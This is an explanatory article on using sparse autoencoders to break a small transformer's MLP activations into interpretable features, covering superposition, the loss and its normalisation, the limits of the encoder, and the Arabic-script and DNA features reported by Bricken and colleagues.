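# Decomposing a language model's MLP activations with an L1-penalised sparse autoencoder

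## Why the neurons of an MLP layer are hard to read

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network with a single hidden layer, trained to reconstruct another network's internal activations with only a few of its own hidden units active at a time. Researchers mainly use SAEs on language models for mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained network computes its outputs, part by part. Neurons are the obvious parts to start with, but most neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated things. An SAE provides a different set of parts, usually many more than there are neurons, and researchers hope that each responds to one recognisable thing.

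### The layer and its activations

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each token position has a vector of numbers, called the residual stream, which passes through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between positions, followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which processes each position separately. Each layer takes the residual stream as input and adds its output back to it.

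Write $r$ for the residual-stream vector at one token. Leaving aside a normalisation step, the MLP layer computes

$$x = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{up}}\,r + b_{\text{up}}), \qquad y = W_{\text{down}}\,x + b_{\text{down}}.$$

The first linear map turns $r$ into a wider vector. The ReLU, a nonlinear function, replaces every negative entry with zero. The second linear map returns the result to the width of the residual stream. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied nearly the smallest possible transformer with such a layer. It has one block, a residual stream of 128 numbers and an MLP layer of 512.

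Each entry of the layer's activation vector $x$ is the activation of one neuron, so $x$ is a point in a space with 512 axes, one per neuron. A direction in that space is a fixed pattern across neurons, such as a lot of neuron 12, some of neuron 41 and a little of neuron 300.

To break activations down into a set of directions, called a dictionary, we can collect them from the hidden vector $x$, the layer's output $y$ or the residual stream. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that the axes of the residual stream are arbitrary. If you multiply its vectors by any invertible matrix and undo the multiplication in the weights that follow, the model makes the same predictions even though the coordinates have changed. The output $y$ is in those same coordinates, so its axes are arbitrary too. This change of coordinates doesn't work for $x$, because the ReLU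 acts on each entry separately and so singles out the neuron axes. Elhage and colleagues call this a privileged basis. It makes sense to ask what a single coordinate responds to only where there is a privileged basis.

A second difference follows from the sizes of $x$ and $y$. In the model of Bricken and colleagues, $W_{\text{down}}$ maps 512 numbers to 128, so at least 384 independent directions in the hidden space have no effect on the rest of the network. A dictionary trained on $x$ still has to account for variation along those directions, which is absent from $y$.

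Published work uses all of these places. Bricken and colleagues took $x$, after the ReLU. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues worked mainly on the residual streams of two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, but also trained some dictionaries on MLP layers. From here on, "MLP activations" means the hidden vector $x$ after the nonlinearity, unless stated otherwise.

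### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

One of the 512 neurons in the one-layer model fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, which have no obvious connection. When this neuron is active on a token, an analyst can tell that the token probably comes from one of these contexts, but not which one. The neuron's effects are hard to interpret for the same reason. If its output weights make certain next tokens more likely, it is unclear which of the contexts this is useful for.

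Interpretability researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things, and monosemantic if it responds to only one. The classic example of a polysemantic neuron is one in the vision model Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Vision models also contain many monosemantic neurons, such as curve detectors. According to Elhage and colleagues, monosemantic neurons appear to be rare in large language models.

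Bricken and colleagues had an annotator rate how well neurons and SAE features from their small model could be explained, on a scale that ran up to 14, without knowing which were which. The median neuron scored 0, which meant that the annotator could not even form a hypothesis about it. The exact score is only a rough guide, because the annotator was one of the authors and the sample was small (162 neurons and features together). The examples came from the whole range of each unit's activation, because many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic to someone who inspects only the inputs that activate them most.

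### More features than neurons

The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis: a layer represents more features than it has neurons, and does so by giving each its own direction. "Feature" in this sentence means a variable that the language model represents, such as "this text is in Korean". To keep it apart from the hidden units of an SAE, which also go by the name of features, the term here will be *true feature*. If true features $1, 2, 3, \ldots$ have values $f_1, f_2, f_3, \ldots$ on a token and directions $d_1, d_2, d_3, \ldots$ of length one, the hypothesis takes the activation vector to be approximately their weighted sum,

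$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i ,$$

with $b$ a constant offset. Polysemantic neurons then follow by counting. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) makes the argument with the pigeonhole principle: when there are more true features than neurons, they cannot each have a neuron to themselves, so some neurons must respond to several.

What makes the scheme plausible is the geometry of large spaces. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to one another. Allow the angles to be slightly off, and the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with $n$. The price is interference. Suppose that a later layer tries to read true feature $i$ by projecting the activation vector onto $d_i$. Setting the offset aside, it gets

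$$d_i \cdot x = f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (d_i \cdot d_j)\, f_j ,$$

the right value plus a little of everything else that is active. This is where sparsity comes in. Most true features are presumably absent from most tokens (few tokens refer to Martin Luther King, in an example that Elhage and colleagues give), so nearly all the terms in the sum are zero nearly all the time.

In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through a two-dimensional example. Three unit vectors lie in a plane at 120° to one another, so each pair has a dot product of −½. They represent Korean, Russian and Arabic text, with Korean at $(1, 0)$, Russian at $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and Arabic at $(-0.5, -0.87)$. The value for each language is read back by projecting onto its direction and setting negative results to zero.

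| Active | Point in the plane | Projections (Korean, Russian, Arabic) | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean at 2 | (2, 0) | 2, −1, −1 | 2, 0, 0 |
| Korean and Russian at 1 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three at 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one language active the readout is exact, at any strength, although three values share two numbers. With two active, both come out at half their size. With all three active at equal strength the directions cancel, and no method of any kind could tell the result from an empty input. Meanwhile the first coordinate of the plane, taken as a neuron, responds to all three languages. (The toy lets coordinates go negative, which the activations of a ReLU layer never do.)

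This problem gets worse the more often the true features are active together. If each is active independently on 1% of tokens, two or more are active together on about 3 tokens in 10,000, and the readout is right on roughly 99% of the tokens where any feature is active. If each is active half the time, the readout is wrong on more than half of such tokens. Language features rarely overlap, since a token seldom belongs to two languages. Bricken and colleagues found a neuron in their model that responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and they suggest that this rarity is why the neuron combines them.

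A drawing shows that such an arrangement can work, and Elhage and colleagues used synthetic data to test whether training would produce one. Their inputs were lists of values, each zero with some fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A small network compressed each list into fewer numbers with a matrix $W$ and then approximated the original as $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx + b)$, where $x$ now stands for the list. With five values and two dimensions, the result depended on how often the values were zero. When they were never zero, the network gave the two most important values a dimension each and dropped the rest. At 80% zeros, it kept four values, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon.

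The same network without the ReLU never does this, because an overlap between two directions adds $(W_i \cdot W_j)^2$ to the loss, whatever its sign. With the ReLU, and a single value active at full strength, the overlap instead adds $\mathrm{ReLU}(W_i \cdot W_j + b_j)^2$. Negative overlaps then add nothing, as in the plane with three languages, and a slightly negative bias cancels small positive ones too. But that bias also lowers the values that should come through.

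Elhage and colleagues called it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks, and the evidence from trained language models is still indirect. Polysemantic neurons can also arise in other ways. In the simplest example, from Shi and colleagues, two true features start on two neuron axes and the pair is rotated by 45°. Both neurons then respond to both features, although the feature directions are still at right angles and nothing is in superposition. In small models with room to spare, random starting weights can also put several true features on one neuron, and training may leave them there. Nobody has measured how much each mechanism contributes in a trained language model.

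Perhaps the most suggestive evidence for superposition comes from work by Gurnee and colleagues in 2023, as reported by Shi and colleagues. They found neurons in the early layers of the Pythia models that detect particular compound words, but each of these neurons also fires on unrelated word sequences. For one compound, the sum of three such neurons separates the target almost perfectly from the other token combinations observed. This pattern is expected under superposition, but it does not show that the layer holds more true features than neurons, and Gurnee and colleagues did not try to show this.

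The assumption that each true feature has one direction also has exceptions. Researchers have found days of the week and months of the year arranged in circles in the activations, with each circle taking up two dimensions. Nobody knows how common such shapes are.

### Finding the directions again

If the hypothesis is roughly right, the task is to recover the directions and their values from the activation vectors. Statisticians and neuroscientists already called this problem dictionary learning. It extends sparse coding, which represents a data vector as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a dictionary, by also learning the dictionary from the data. A dictionary is overcomplete if it has more vectors than the data have dimensions. The dictionary that Bricken and colleagues examined most closely has 4,096 vectors for 512 neurons, and their largest has 131,072.

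Two measures of sparsity are common in this subject. The L0 norm of a list of weights is the number of nonzero weights, and the L1 norm is the sum of the weights' absolute values. For the list (3, 0, 0, 1, 0), the L0 norm is 2 and the L1 norm is 4. In work on SAEs, "L0" usually means the average number of features active per token.

The aim is to keep L0 small, but L0 is awkward to train on. It stays the same as a weight shrinks and drops only when the weight reaches zero, so it is no help to a method that improves the weights in small steps. L1 is a convenient substitute because it falls steadily as the weight shrinks. However, penalising L1 also discourages large weights, since doubling a weight doubles its contribution to L1 but leaves L0 unchanged.

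Even when the dictionary is known, there are 4,096 unknown weights and only 512 known numbers, so infinitely many solutions are exact. In the plane, the three directions add up to zero, so the point (2, 0) is twice the Korean direction, but it is also 3 of Korean plus 1 each of Russian and Arabic. In general, the weights can be $2+t$, $t$ and $t$ for any $t \ge 0$. Their L1 norm is $2+3t$, which is smallest at $t = 0$, so minimising it gives a single sparse solution in which only Korean is active.

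Compressed sensing is the branch of mathematics that studies this effect. Shi and colleagues summarise one of its results: for a suitable dictionary of $m$ vectors with at most $k$ active at once, minimising L1 recovers the weights exactly from on the order of $k \log(m/k)$ measurements. The number of measurements therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of active features and only slowly with the size of the dictionary. A single linear map needs a width that grows almost with the square of $k$ to recover every such combination to within a small error. Nonlinearity helps even with only two rare on-off features stored at opposite ends of one line. The best linear readout explains half the variance of each, while a ReLU readout approaches all of it as the features become rarer.

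Even where recovery is possible, finding the sparsest exact solution is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. There are about $10^{29}$ ways to choose which 10 of 4,096 features are active on a token, and the search would have to run again for each of billions of tokens. The guarantees also assume a known dictionary with the right properties, but a language model's dictionary is unknown. Cunningham and colleagues aim for a dictionary that contains, for every true feature, a vector close to its direction, and nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check it against. A dictionary can reconstruct the activations well even if its directions are wrong.

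### Origins

Sparse coding entered neuroscience in 1996, when Bruno Olshausen and David Field used it to model how the visual system might encode natural images. Over the following decades, researchers applied it and related methods to word embeddings, the vectors that represent words, and in 2021 Yun and colleagues applied dictionary learning to the residual stream of a 12-layer transformer. In September 2022, Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published toy models that gave researchers a clearer reason to use this approach. They proposed dictionary learning as one way to deal with superposition, along with training models that have none. Lee Sharkey and colleagues followed this suggestion in a series of interim reports, which used an SAE on a one-layer transformer. In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues published a fuller study of the Pythia models, and Bricken and colleagues,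 also at Anthropic, published one of the MLP layer with 512 neurons. Shi and colleagues report that by 2024 dictionaries had reached 16 million features for GPT-4 and 34 million for Claude 3 Sonnet, and that about 12 million of the Claude features were ever active.

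## The second network and how it is trained

Dictionary learning has to find a direction for each feature and the feature's value on each token. A sparse autoencoder does this with two layers. The encoder takes an activation vector and computes a value for every feature. The decoder, which stores the directions, multiplies each one by its feature's value and adds up the results. Training adjusts both layers together so that the sum is close to the original vector while most of the values are zero. The language model does not change during training and only supplies the activation vectors.

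### Encoder, decoder and loss

Let $n$ be the width of the activation vector and $m$ the dictionary size. For an activation vector $x$, Bricken and colleagues compute

$$\bar{x} = x - b_d, \qquad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e\,\bar{x} + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d\, f + b_d .$$

The encoder matrix $W_e$ has $m$ rows of $n$ numbers, and row $i$ is the pattern across neurons that turns feature $i$ on. The encoder bias $b_e$ has one number per feature. A negative entry acts as a threshold, because the feature fires only if the match between the input and the feature's row exceeds the entry's magnitude. The encoder's output $f$ is the list of $m$ feature activations.

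The decoder matrix $W_d$ has $m$ columns, each a vector of $n$ numbers with unit norm. Column $i$, written $d_i$, is the direction of feature $i$, and the columns together are the dictionary. The decoder bias $b_d$ has one number per neuron and corresponds to the constant offset in the superposition formula. The output $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction.

Over a dataset $X$ of $|X|$ activation vectors, training minimises

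$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \Big( \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1 \Big).$$

The first term of the loss is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 coefficient $\lambda$ times the sum of the feature activations, which the ReLU keeps non-negative. Reducing one term tends to increase the other. At $\lambda = 0$, the loss has no penalty for activating many features. If $\lambda$ is large enough, turning every feature off and outputting $b_d$ for every token minimises the loss.

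### One pass by hand

Take two neurons and three features, with these made-up weights:

| Feature | Encoder row | Encoder bias | Decoder vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −1) | −0.2 | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (0.2, 1.4) | −0.2 | (0.8, 0.6) |
| 3 | (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.2 | (−0.6, 0.8) |

Let $b_d = (1, 1)$, $\lambda = 0.1$ and the activation vector $x = (3, 1)$. Subtracting the bias gives $\bar{x} = (2, 0)$. This is twice the direction of feature 1, so ideally the encoder outputs 2 for feature 1 and 0 for the others.

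The encoder gets close to that:

- Feature 1: $1 \cdot 2 - 1 \cdot 0 - 0.2 = 1.8$.
- Feature 2: $0.2 \cdot 2 + 1.4 \cdot 0 - 0.2 = 0.2$.
- Feature 3: $-0.6 \cdot 2 + 0.8 \cdot 0 - 0.2 = -1.4$, which the ReLU turns into 0.

The decoder adds $1.8 \cdot (1, 0)$ and $0.2 \cdot (0.8, 0.6)$ to get $(1.96, 0.12)$, and adding the bias gives $\hat{x} = (2.96, 1.12)$. The difference from $x$ is $(0.04, -0.12)$, so the squared error is $0.0016 + 0.0144 = 0.016$. The L1 norm is $1.8 + 0.2 = 2$, so the penalty is $0.1 \cdot 2 = 0.2$. The loss on this token is 0.216, and nearly all of it comes from the penalty.

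### The bias at both ends

MLP activations after a ReLU are never negative, so their average is above zero. Without a decoder bias $b_d$, the features would have to supply this offset on every token, which would increase the L1 penalty. In the example, rebuilding $(3, 1)$ exactly without $b_d$ requires activations of about 1.67 for both features 1 and 2, which raises the L1 norm from 2 to 3.33.

Subtracting the same bias at the input is a subtler choice. If the encoder above received $(3, 1)$ instead of $(2, 0)$, feature 2 would come out at 1.8 instead of 0.2. But a different encoder bias would repair this, since

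$$W_e(x - b_d) + b_e = W_e\,x + (b_e - W_e\,b_d).$$

The subtraction therefore doesn't let the network compute anything new, and its only possible benefit is to make training easier. Bricken and colleagues report that it helped on toy problems whose data had an offset, where their autoencoder failed to show the pattern they were looking for until they added a learned bias at both ends. They start $b_d$ at the geometric median of the data, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activation vectors. They say their evidence for such choices is partly anecdotal, because they adopted them at different times and did not test each one rigorously.

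Anthropic later stopped subtracting the decoder bias from the input but still added it to the output. Cunningham and colleagues' design has no decoder bias.

### Separate encoder and decoder weights

An autoencoder has tied weights if its encoder matrix is the transpose of its decoder matrix, so that the same vector both detects a feature and represents it. Cunningham and colleagues tied their weights because they expected each feature's encoder and decoder directions to be the same or very similar, and because tying halves the memory and gives each feature a single direction. They found that tying did not hurt performance on the residual stream but reduced it somewhat on MLP activations.

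Tied weights cause trouble when features have similar directions. For vectors of length one, the dot product is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for a right angle. Features 1 and 2 in the example have a cosine of 0.8. With tied weights and the same biases, feature 2 would have the value $0.8 \cdot 2 - 0.2 = 1.4$ on a token where it should be zero. This would raise the squared error from 0.016 to 1.55 and the L1 norm from 2 to 3.2. A bias of −1.6 would bring feature 2 to zero here, but then its value would be only 0.4 on a token where it should be 2.

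The separate encoder rows avoid this by pointing further apart than the decoder vectors. On a token where feature 2 should be 2, they give 0.2 for feature 1 and 1.8 for feature 2, the reverse of the first pass. Bricken and colleagues found the same pattern in their trained dictionaries. Three of their features respond to different kinds of base64 strings (a way of writing binary data as text) and have similar decoder vectors, but their encoder rows point further apart, which reduces crosstalk.

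Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside Anthropic, compared the encoder and decoder weights in a replication published with the paper by Bricken and colleagues. In a different one-layer model, he found that the median cosine similarity between a feature's encoder row and its decoder vector was only 0.5. He takes this as evidence that the two have different roles, with the encoder row detecting the feature with as little interference as possible and the decoder vector approximating the true feature's direction. By convention, a feature's direction means its decoder vector.

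### The length of the decoder vectors

The unit-length rule prevents training from lowering the loss just by rescaling the weights. If we multiply every decoder vector in the example by 10 and divide every encoder row and encoder bias by 10, the feature activations become 0.18, 0.02 and 0, and the reconstruction is still $(2.96, 1.12)$ because the two changes cancel. But the L1 norm falls from 2 to 0.2 and the loss from 0.216 to 0.036. The same features are active, so the code is no sparser.

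Dividing the encoder's weights and biases by any factor $c > 0$ and multiplying the decoder's weights by $c$ leaves the reconstruction unchanged, since $\mathrm{ReLU}(z/c) = \mathrm{ReLU}(z)/c$. As $c$ grows, the L1 penalty shrinks towards zero, whatever the value of $\lambda$. If the decoder's weights are unconstrained, training can keep lowering the loss this way, which weakens the pressure towards sparsity.

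Adam, the training algorithm, bases its steps on running averages of past gradients. If each decoder vector is only reset to length one after every step, those averages include changes of length that the reset cancels. Bricken and colleagues instead removed the part of the gradient that points along the vector before taking each step, which gave a small but real reduction in loss.

A later design puts the length into the penalty. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the decoder vectors can have any length, and the loss on one token is

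$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\, \lVert d_i \rVert_2 .$$

Stretching the vectors by 10 no longer lowers the penalty, because feature 1 now contributes $0.18 \cdot 10 = 1.8$, as before. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used this loss on the production model Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, and *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) gives it as one way to implement an SAE. With this loss, the product $f_i \lVert d_i \rVert_2$ should be read as the feature's activation.

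After training, one can rescale each decoder vector to unit length by dividing it by its length and multiplying the matching encoder row and bias by that same length. This leaves the reconstruction and the penalty unchanged. The weighted loss and the unit-length rule therefore have the same best solutions, up to rescaling, so any advantage must come from how training reaches them. Anthropic considered the weighted penalty the most important of its changes, but had not tested all of them separately. With the older setup, large dictionaries often ended up with a higher loss, many dead features or many nearly identical ones.

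### Why λ does not carry over between papers

A value of $\lambda$ means little without the conventions behind it. The formula of Bricken and colleagues shows the squared error as a sum over neurons, but a note beside it explains that they average it over the elements of the vector, while they sum the L1 term over features. Multiplying their loss by $n$ shows the effect:

$$n\left(\frac{1}{n}\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1\right) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + n\lambda \lVert f \rVert_1 .$$

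Bricken and colleagues average the squared error over the 512 neurons, so a given $\lambda$ in their loss acts like a coefficient 512 times as large in a loss that sums the squared error. The loss that Cunningham and colleagues give does not average the error, so their coefficient of 0.00086 is not on the same scale as one from Bricken and colleagues.

The right value of $\lambda$ also depends on the size of the activations. If every activation vector doubles in length and the features double with it, the squared error quadruples but the L1 norm only doubles, so $\lambda$ must also double to keep the same balance. Anthropic therefore first multiplies the whole dataset by a constant that makes the average length of a vector $\sqrt{n}$. Its default is then $\lambda = 5$. Templeton and colleagues also used 5 and warn that the number is only meaningful with this normalisation.

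Suppose someone trains an SAE on 512 neurons with Anthropic's conventions and $\lambda = 5$. If they had scaled the vectors to an average length of 1 instead of $\sqrt{512} \approx 22.6$, they would need a coefficient of about 0.22 to get the same trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity. If they had kept the scaling but averaged the squared error over the neurons instead of summing it, they would need about 0.01.

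Even after normalising, the same $\lambda$ can give different levels of sparsity. With $\lambda = 5$ and 131,072 features, Anthropic measured an L0 of 39 on the MLP layer of a one-layer model and 70 on an MLP layer of a four-layer model. L0 is a better basis for comparison than $\lambda$, but it isn't very stable. In one case, halving the number of features and training for twice as long changed the squared error and the L1 norm by less than 1% but reduced L0 by 30%.

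### The reference setup

Much of the evidence about MLP dictionaries comes from experiments by Bricken and colleagues. They trained their one-layer transformer, which has 512 MLP neurons, on 100 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text. They hoped that training such a small model on so much text would give cleaner representations, but did not test this. They chose a single layer because a small model probably has fewer true features and because its output scores depend almost linearly on the features, which makes each feature's effect easy to calculate.

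To collect training data for the SAEs, they ran the transformer on 40 million passages and recorded the MLP activations. They took 250 tokens from each passage, which gave 10 billion activation vectors, and shuffled them so that each batch mixed vectors from many passages. They trained the SAEs on batches of 8,192 vectors for one million steps, or about 8.2 billion vectors, without repeating any. At four points in the first 100,000 steps, they restarted features that had stopped firing. In their subjective judgement, more data made the features look sharper and easier to interpret.

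The dictionaries range from 512 features (an expansion factor of 1) to 131,072 (a factor of 256). With 4,096 features, the encoder and decoder matrices together have about 4.2 million weights. The MLP layer's two matrices have 131,072 weights, so the SAE is 32 times as large as the layer it decomposes.

Bricken and colleagues trained two transformers, A and B, that differ only in their random starting weights. A name such as A/1 refers to one dictionary trained on transformer A, and A/1/3450 refers to feature 3450 in that dictionary. The runs A/0 to A/5 use the same L1 coefficient but increasingly large dictionaries. A/0 has 512 features, and A/1, the dictionary they studied most closely, has 4,096. B/1 was trained with the same settings as A/1, but on transformer B's activations from different tokens. Comparing the two lets them check whether a feature of A/1 also appears in a separately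 trained model.

### Is a one-layer encoder strong enough?

Classical sparse coding works without an encoder. It searches for the best feature values for each activation vector in many small steps, then improves the dictionary and repeats. An SAE instead learns an encoder, a single function that computes the values in one pass. Statisticians call this amortised inference. The amortisation gap is the difference between the encoder's values and the best available ones.

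The gap appears even in the small example. With the dictionary fixed and $\lambda = 0.1$, the lowest possible loss for $x = (3, 1)$ is 0.1975, reached when feature 1 is 1.95 and the others are zero. (The L1 penalty keeps feature 1 below 2, an effect known as shrinkage.) The encoder left feature 2 slightly on and had a loss of 0.216.

Bricken and colleagues tried several classical methods, then chose SAEs for two reasons. First, an SAE can train on billions of vectors, a scale they believed was necessary to find the features of a model trained on varied text. Second, they worried that the stronger methods might be "too strong", because a search over many steps could recover features that the language model itself cannot extract from the activations. Exact sparse recovery is NP-hard, and the language model is certainly not solving it on every token. An SAE encoder is a linear map followed by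 a ReLU, much like the first half of an MLP layer, so it should be about as good as the model at separating features.

This argument fits deep models better than the one-layer transformer studied in the paper. In a deep model, later MLP layers can pick out features with their own linear maps and ReLUs. In a one-layer transformer, the MLP activations $x$ pass only through linear maps and a normalisation step on their way to the output, so even a ReLU encoder can separate features in ways that no later part of the model does.

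The main objection is that a one-layer encoder is too weak. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proved that such an encoder cannot recover every sparse combination of features, even under conditions where compressed sensing can. For example, the directions of the three languages in the plane, $d_K$, $d_R$ and $d_A$ (Korean, Russian and Arabic), add up to zero. If at most two languages are active at once, only one combination of activations produces each point in the plane, so a good enough method can always find it.

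A one-layer encoder computes the value for Korean as $\mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot x + b)$. To give the correct value at every strength when only Korean is active, it needs $w \cdot d_K = 1$ and $b = 0$. For the value to stay correct when Russian or Arabic is also active, it needs $w \cdot d_R = 0$ and $w \cdot d_A = 0$. But the three directions sum to zero, so $w \cdot d_K = -(w \cdot d_R + w \cdot d_A) = 0$, which contradicts the first condition, and no choice of weights works. The theorem covers all sparse combinations, though, and an encoder may still do well on the ones that are common in real data.

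To see how much this matters, O'Neill and colleagues generated data from 16 known features, three of them active at a time, compressed into eight dimensions. When the dictionary and the feature values were both unknown, the correlation between learned and true values was over 10% higher for sparse coding than for the SAE. An encoder with an extra hidden layer predicted the values only slightly better than the SAE, but it found a dictionary about 10% closer to the true one. These data were simple, with uncorrelated features and a fixed number active.

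O'Neill and colleagues then trained dictionaries of 16,896 features on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, a language model from OpenAI. GPT-4o wrote descriptions of 500 random features per method, and a second copy of GPT-4o used each description to predict which examples would activate the feature. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median score was about 0.6 for the ordinary SAE and 0.83 for the encoder with a hidden layer. The encoder with a hidden layer also reconstructed the activations slightly better with fewer active features. A sparse-coding method that took 100 steps per batch did no better than the SAE, which the researchers attributed to poor tuning. They could not explain why the extra layer helped so much. The descriptions were based on each feature's ten strongest activations, which can make a feature look more coherent than it is.

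O'Neill and colleagues conclude that interpretable features do not require a simple encoder. They add that limiting the encoder to one linear map and one ReLU seems too strict, because a transformer builds up its activations over several rounds of computation. The GPT-2 result supports the first point, but it does not show that the model can use the features. A feature could be easy to describe because it tracks something in the text, even if no later part of the model uses it. Testing this would require comparing how the features from each encoder affect the model's output.

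Another option is to keep the trained dictionary and replace only the encoder. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which calls the standard encoder "a weak function with a range of issues", did this by searching for the feature values again on each input. This separates the quality of the dictionary from that of the encoder, but the directions still come from an ordinary SAE, and a stronger search cannot add new ones. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) points out that the quality of these directions also limits how much such a search can gain.

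More recent designs train encoders that work in several steps. The encoder in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) repeats its encoding step five times, each time passing the current feature values through a learned matrix so that active features can adjust the others. Matching pursuit, an older algorithm, picks one feature at a time, subtracts its contribution and looks for the next in what remains. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* reviews tests on the model Gemma-2-2B in which SAEs with a matching pursuit encoder gave better reconstructions than ordinary SAEs. But they took much longer to train and did worse at sparse probing, which tests whether a few features are enough to predict a known property of the text.

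Decode Research's *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, the guide to the SAELens software, says matching pursuit is 10 to 100 times slower and doesn't recommend it for ordinary use. It also lists the ReLU encoder with an L1 penalty as a legacy design, useful for learning how SAEs work. The replacements it recommends keep a single linear map but change the rule for which features are active. BatchTopK keeps a fixed average number of features active across each batch, and JumpReLU gives each feature a learned threshold. Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic have also moved to learned thresholds.

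## What the features reveal about an MLP layer

Training an SAE produces a list of features without labels. To find out what a feature represents, researchers look at the text on which it fires, then change its activation and see how this affects the model's predictions. The second step is an independent check, because an SAE trains only on activation vectors, not on what the model does with them. Bricken and colleagues took both steps for run A/1, the dictionary with 4,096 features. They studied in detail four features that respond to Arabic script, Hebrew script, DNA sequences and base64 strings. They picked these four because a simple program can recognise such text, so the results can't be used to judge how good a typical feature is.

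### The Arabic-script feature

Feature A/1/3450 responds to text in the Arabic script, which Farsi and Urdu also use. To test this description on millions of tokens, Bricken and colleagues needed a score for how Arabic a piece of text is. For a string $s$, they used

$$\log \frac{P(s \mid \text{Arabic})}{P(s)} = \log \frac{P(\text{Arabic} \mid s)}{P(\text{Arabic})},$$

where the two sides are equal by Bayes' rule. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, keeps Arabic characters in their own blocks, which makes $P(\text{Arabic} \mid s)$ easy to set. It is 1 if every character in the string is Arabic and $10^{-10}$ if any character is not. About 0.13% of the training tokens are in Arabic script. With that value for $P(\text{Arabic})$, a fully Arabic string scores $\log(1/0.0013) \approx 6.6$ and any other string about −16.4. The score of a token is the highest score among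 the strings that end with it.

Arabic tokens make up 81% of the tokens that activate the feature, about 620 times their share of all tokens. This share rises from 25% when the feature is barely active to 98% when its activation is above 5. The weak activations matter less because the output of this one-layer model depends almost linearly on the features, so an activation of 0.5 has about a tenth of the effect of an activation of 5. The score also counts punctuation inside Arabic text as non-Arabic, which can make the feature look less specific than it is.

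The feature does not fire on all Arabic text. In a random sample, it stayed off on five occurrences of the prefix "al-", the Arabic word for "the", but another feature, A/1/3134, fired on exactly those tokens. The tokeniser also splits many Arabic characters into two tokens. A/1/3450 usually fires only on the second, while A/1/3399 fires on the first. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the feature's activation and the score, cut off at zero, is 0.74. (A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.)

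To see what the feature does, we need the last step of the model, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score called a logit and converts the logits into probabilities. One unit of activation of feature $i$ changes the logits by approximately

$$w_i = W_U\, N\, W_{\text{down}}\, d_i ,$$

where $W_{\text{down}}$ is the second matrix of the MLP layer, $N$ is a linear approximation of the normalisation step that follows, and $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the residual stream into logits. Only differences between logits matter, so Bricken and colleagues shifted these weights to make their median zero. For the Arabic feature, most of the weights are then close to zero, but a small separate group is much higher. This group consists of Arabic characters and the tokens that make up parts of them.

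These weights could still overstate the feature's effect, for example if it only fires where other features have already made Arabic tokens very unlikely. Bricken and colleagues checked this by ablating the feature. They computed its activation on every token of a passage, replaced $x$ with $x - f_i d_i$ and ran the rest of the model. This leaves everything else in $x$ the same, including whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. In a short Arabic passage, ablation made the model worse at predicting every Arabic token and better at predicting the full stop. In the other passages they show, the only tokens that the feature made less likely were punctuation marks that Arabic shares with other scripts.

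They also gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10, separated by commas, and fixed feature A/1/3450 at the highest value they had observed. The model would normally continue with more numbers, but it produced Arabic script.

Bricken and colleagues found no neuron that responds only to Arabic, so the SAE did not produce the Arabic feature by copying one. Only one of the 512 neurons has any Arabic among the 20 examples that activate it most. Of those 20, one is in Arabic, 18 are in English and one is in Cyrillic. The feature's decoder vector has 27 entries with a magnitude of at least 0.1. The three largest are negative, which means that the feature lowers the reconstructed values of those neurons. The feature correlates best with neuron 489, which responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic is only a small part of that mixture. Neuron 489 is also the best match for the Hebrew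 feature, with a correlation of only 0.1, and someone who examined this model neuron by neuron would have missed both features.

### The DNA feature

Feature A/1/2937 fires on long strings of the capital letters A, C, G and T, which biologists use to write DNA sequences. When active, it mainly raises the logits of tokens such as AGT and GCC. No single neuron matches it. DNA makes up a tiny part of what activates the neuron most correlated with the feature, and the neuron with the largest entry in the feature's decoder vector has no DNA among its top examples.

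This feature may not activate on the first few tokens of a sequence, but by the end of a long sequence it is the only active feature. The Arabic feature, in contrast, overlaps with several others.

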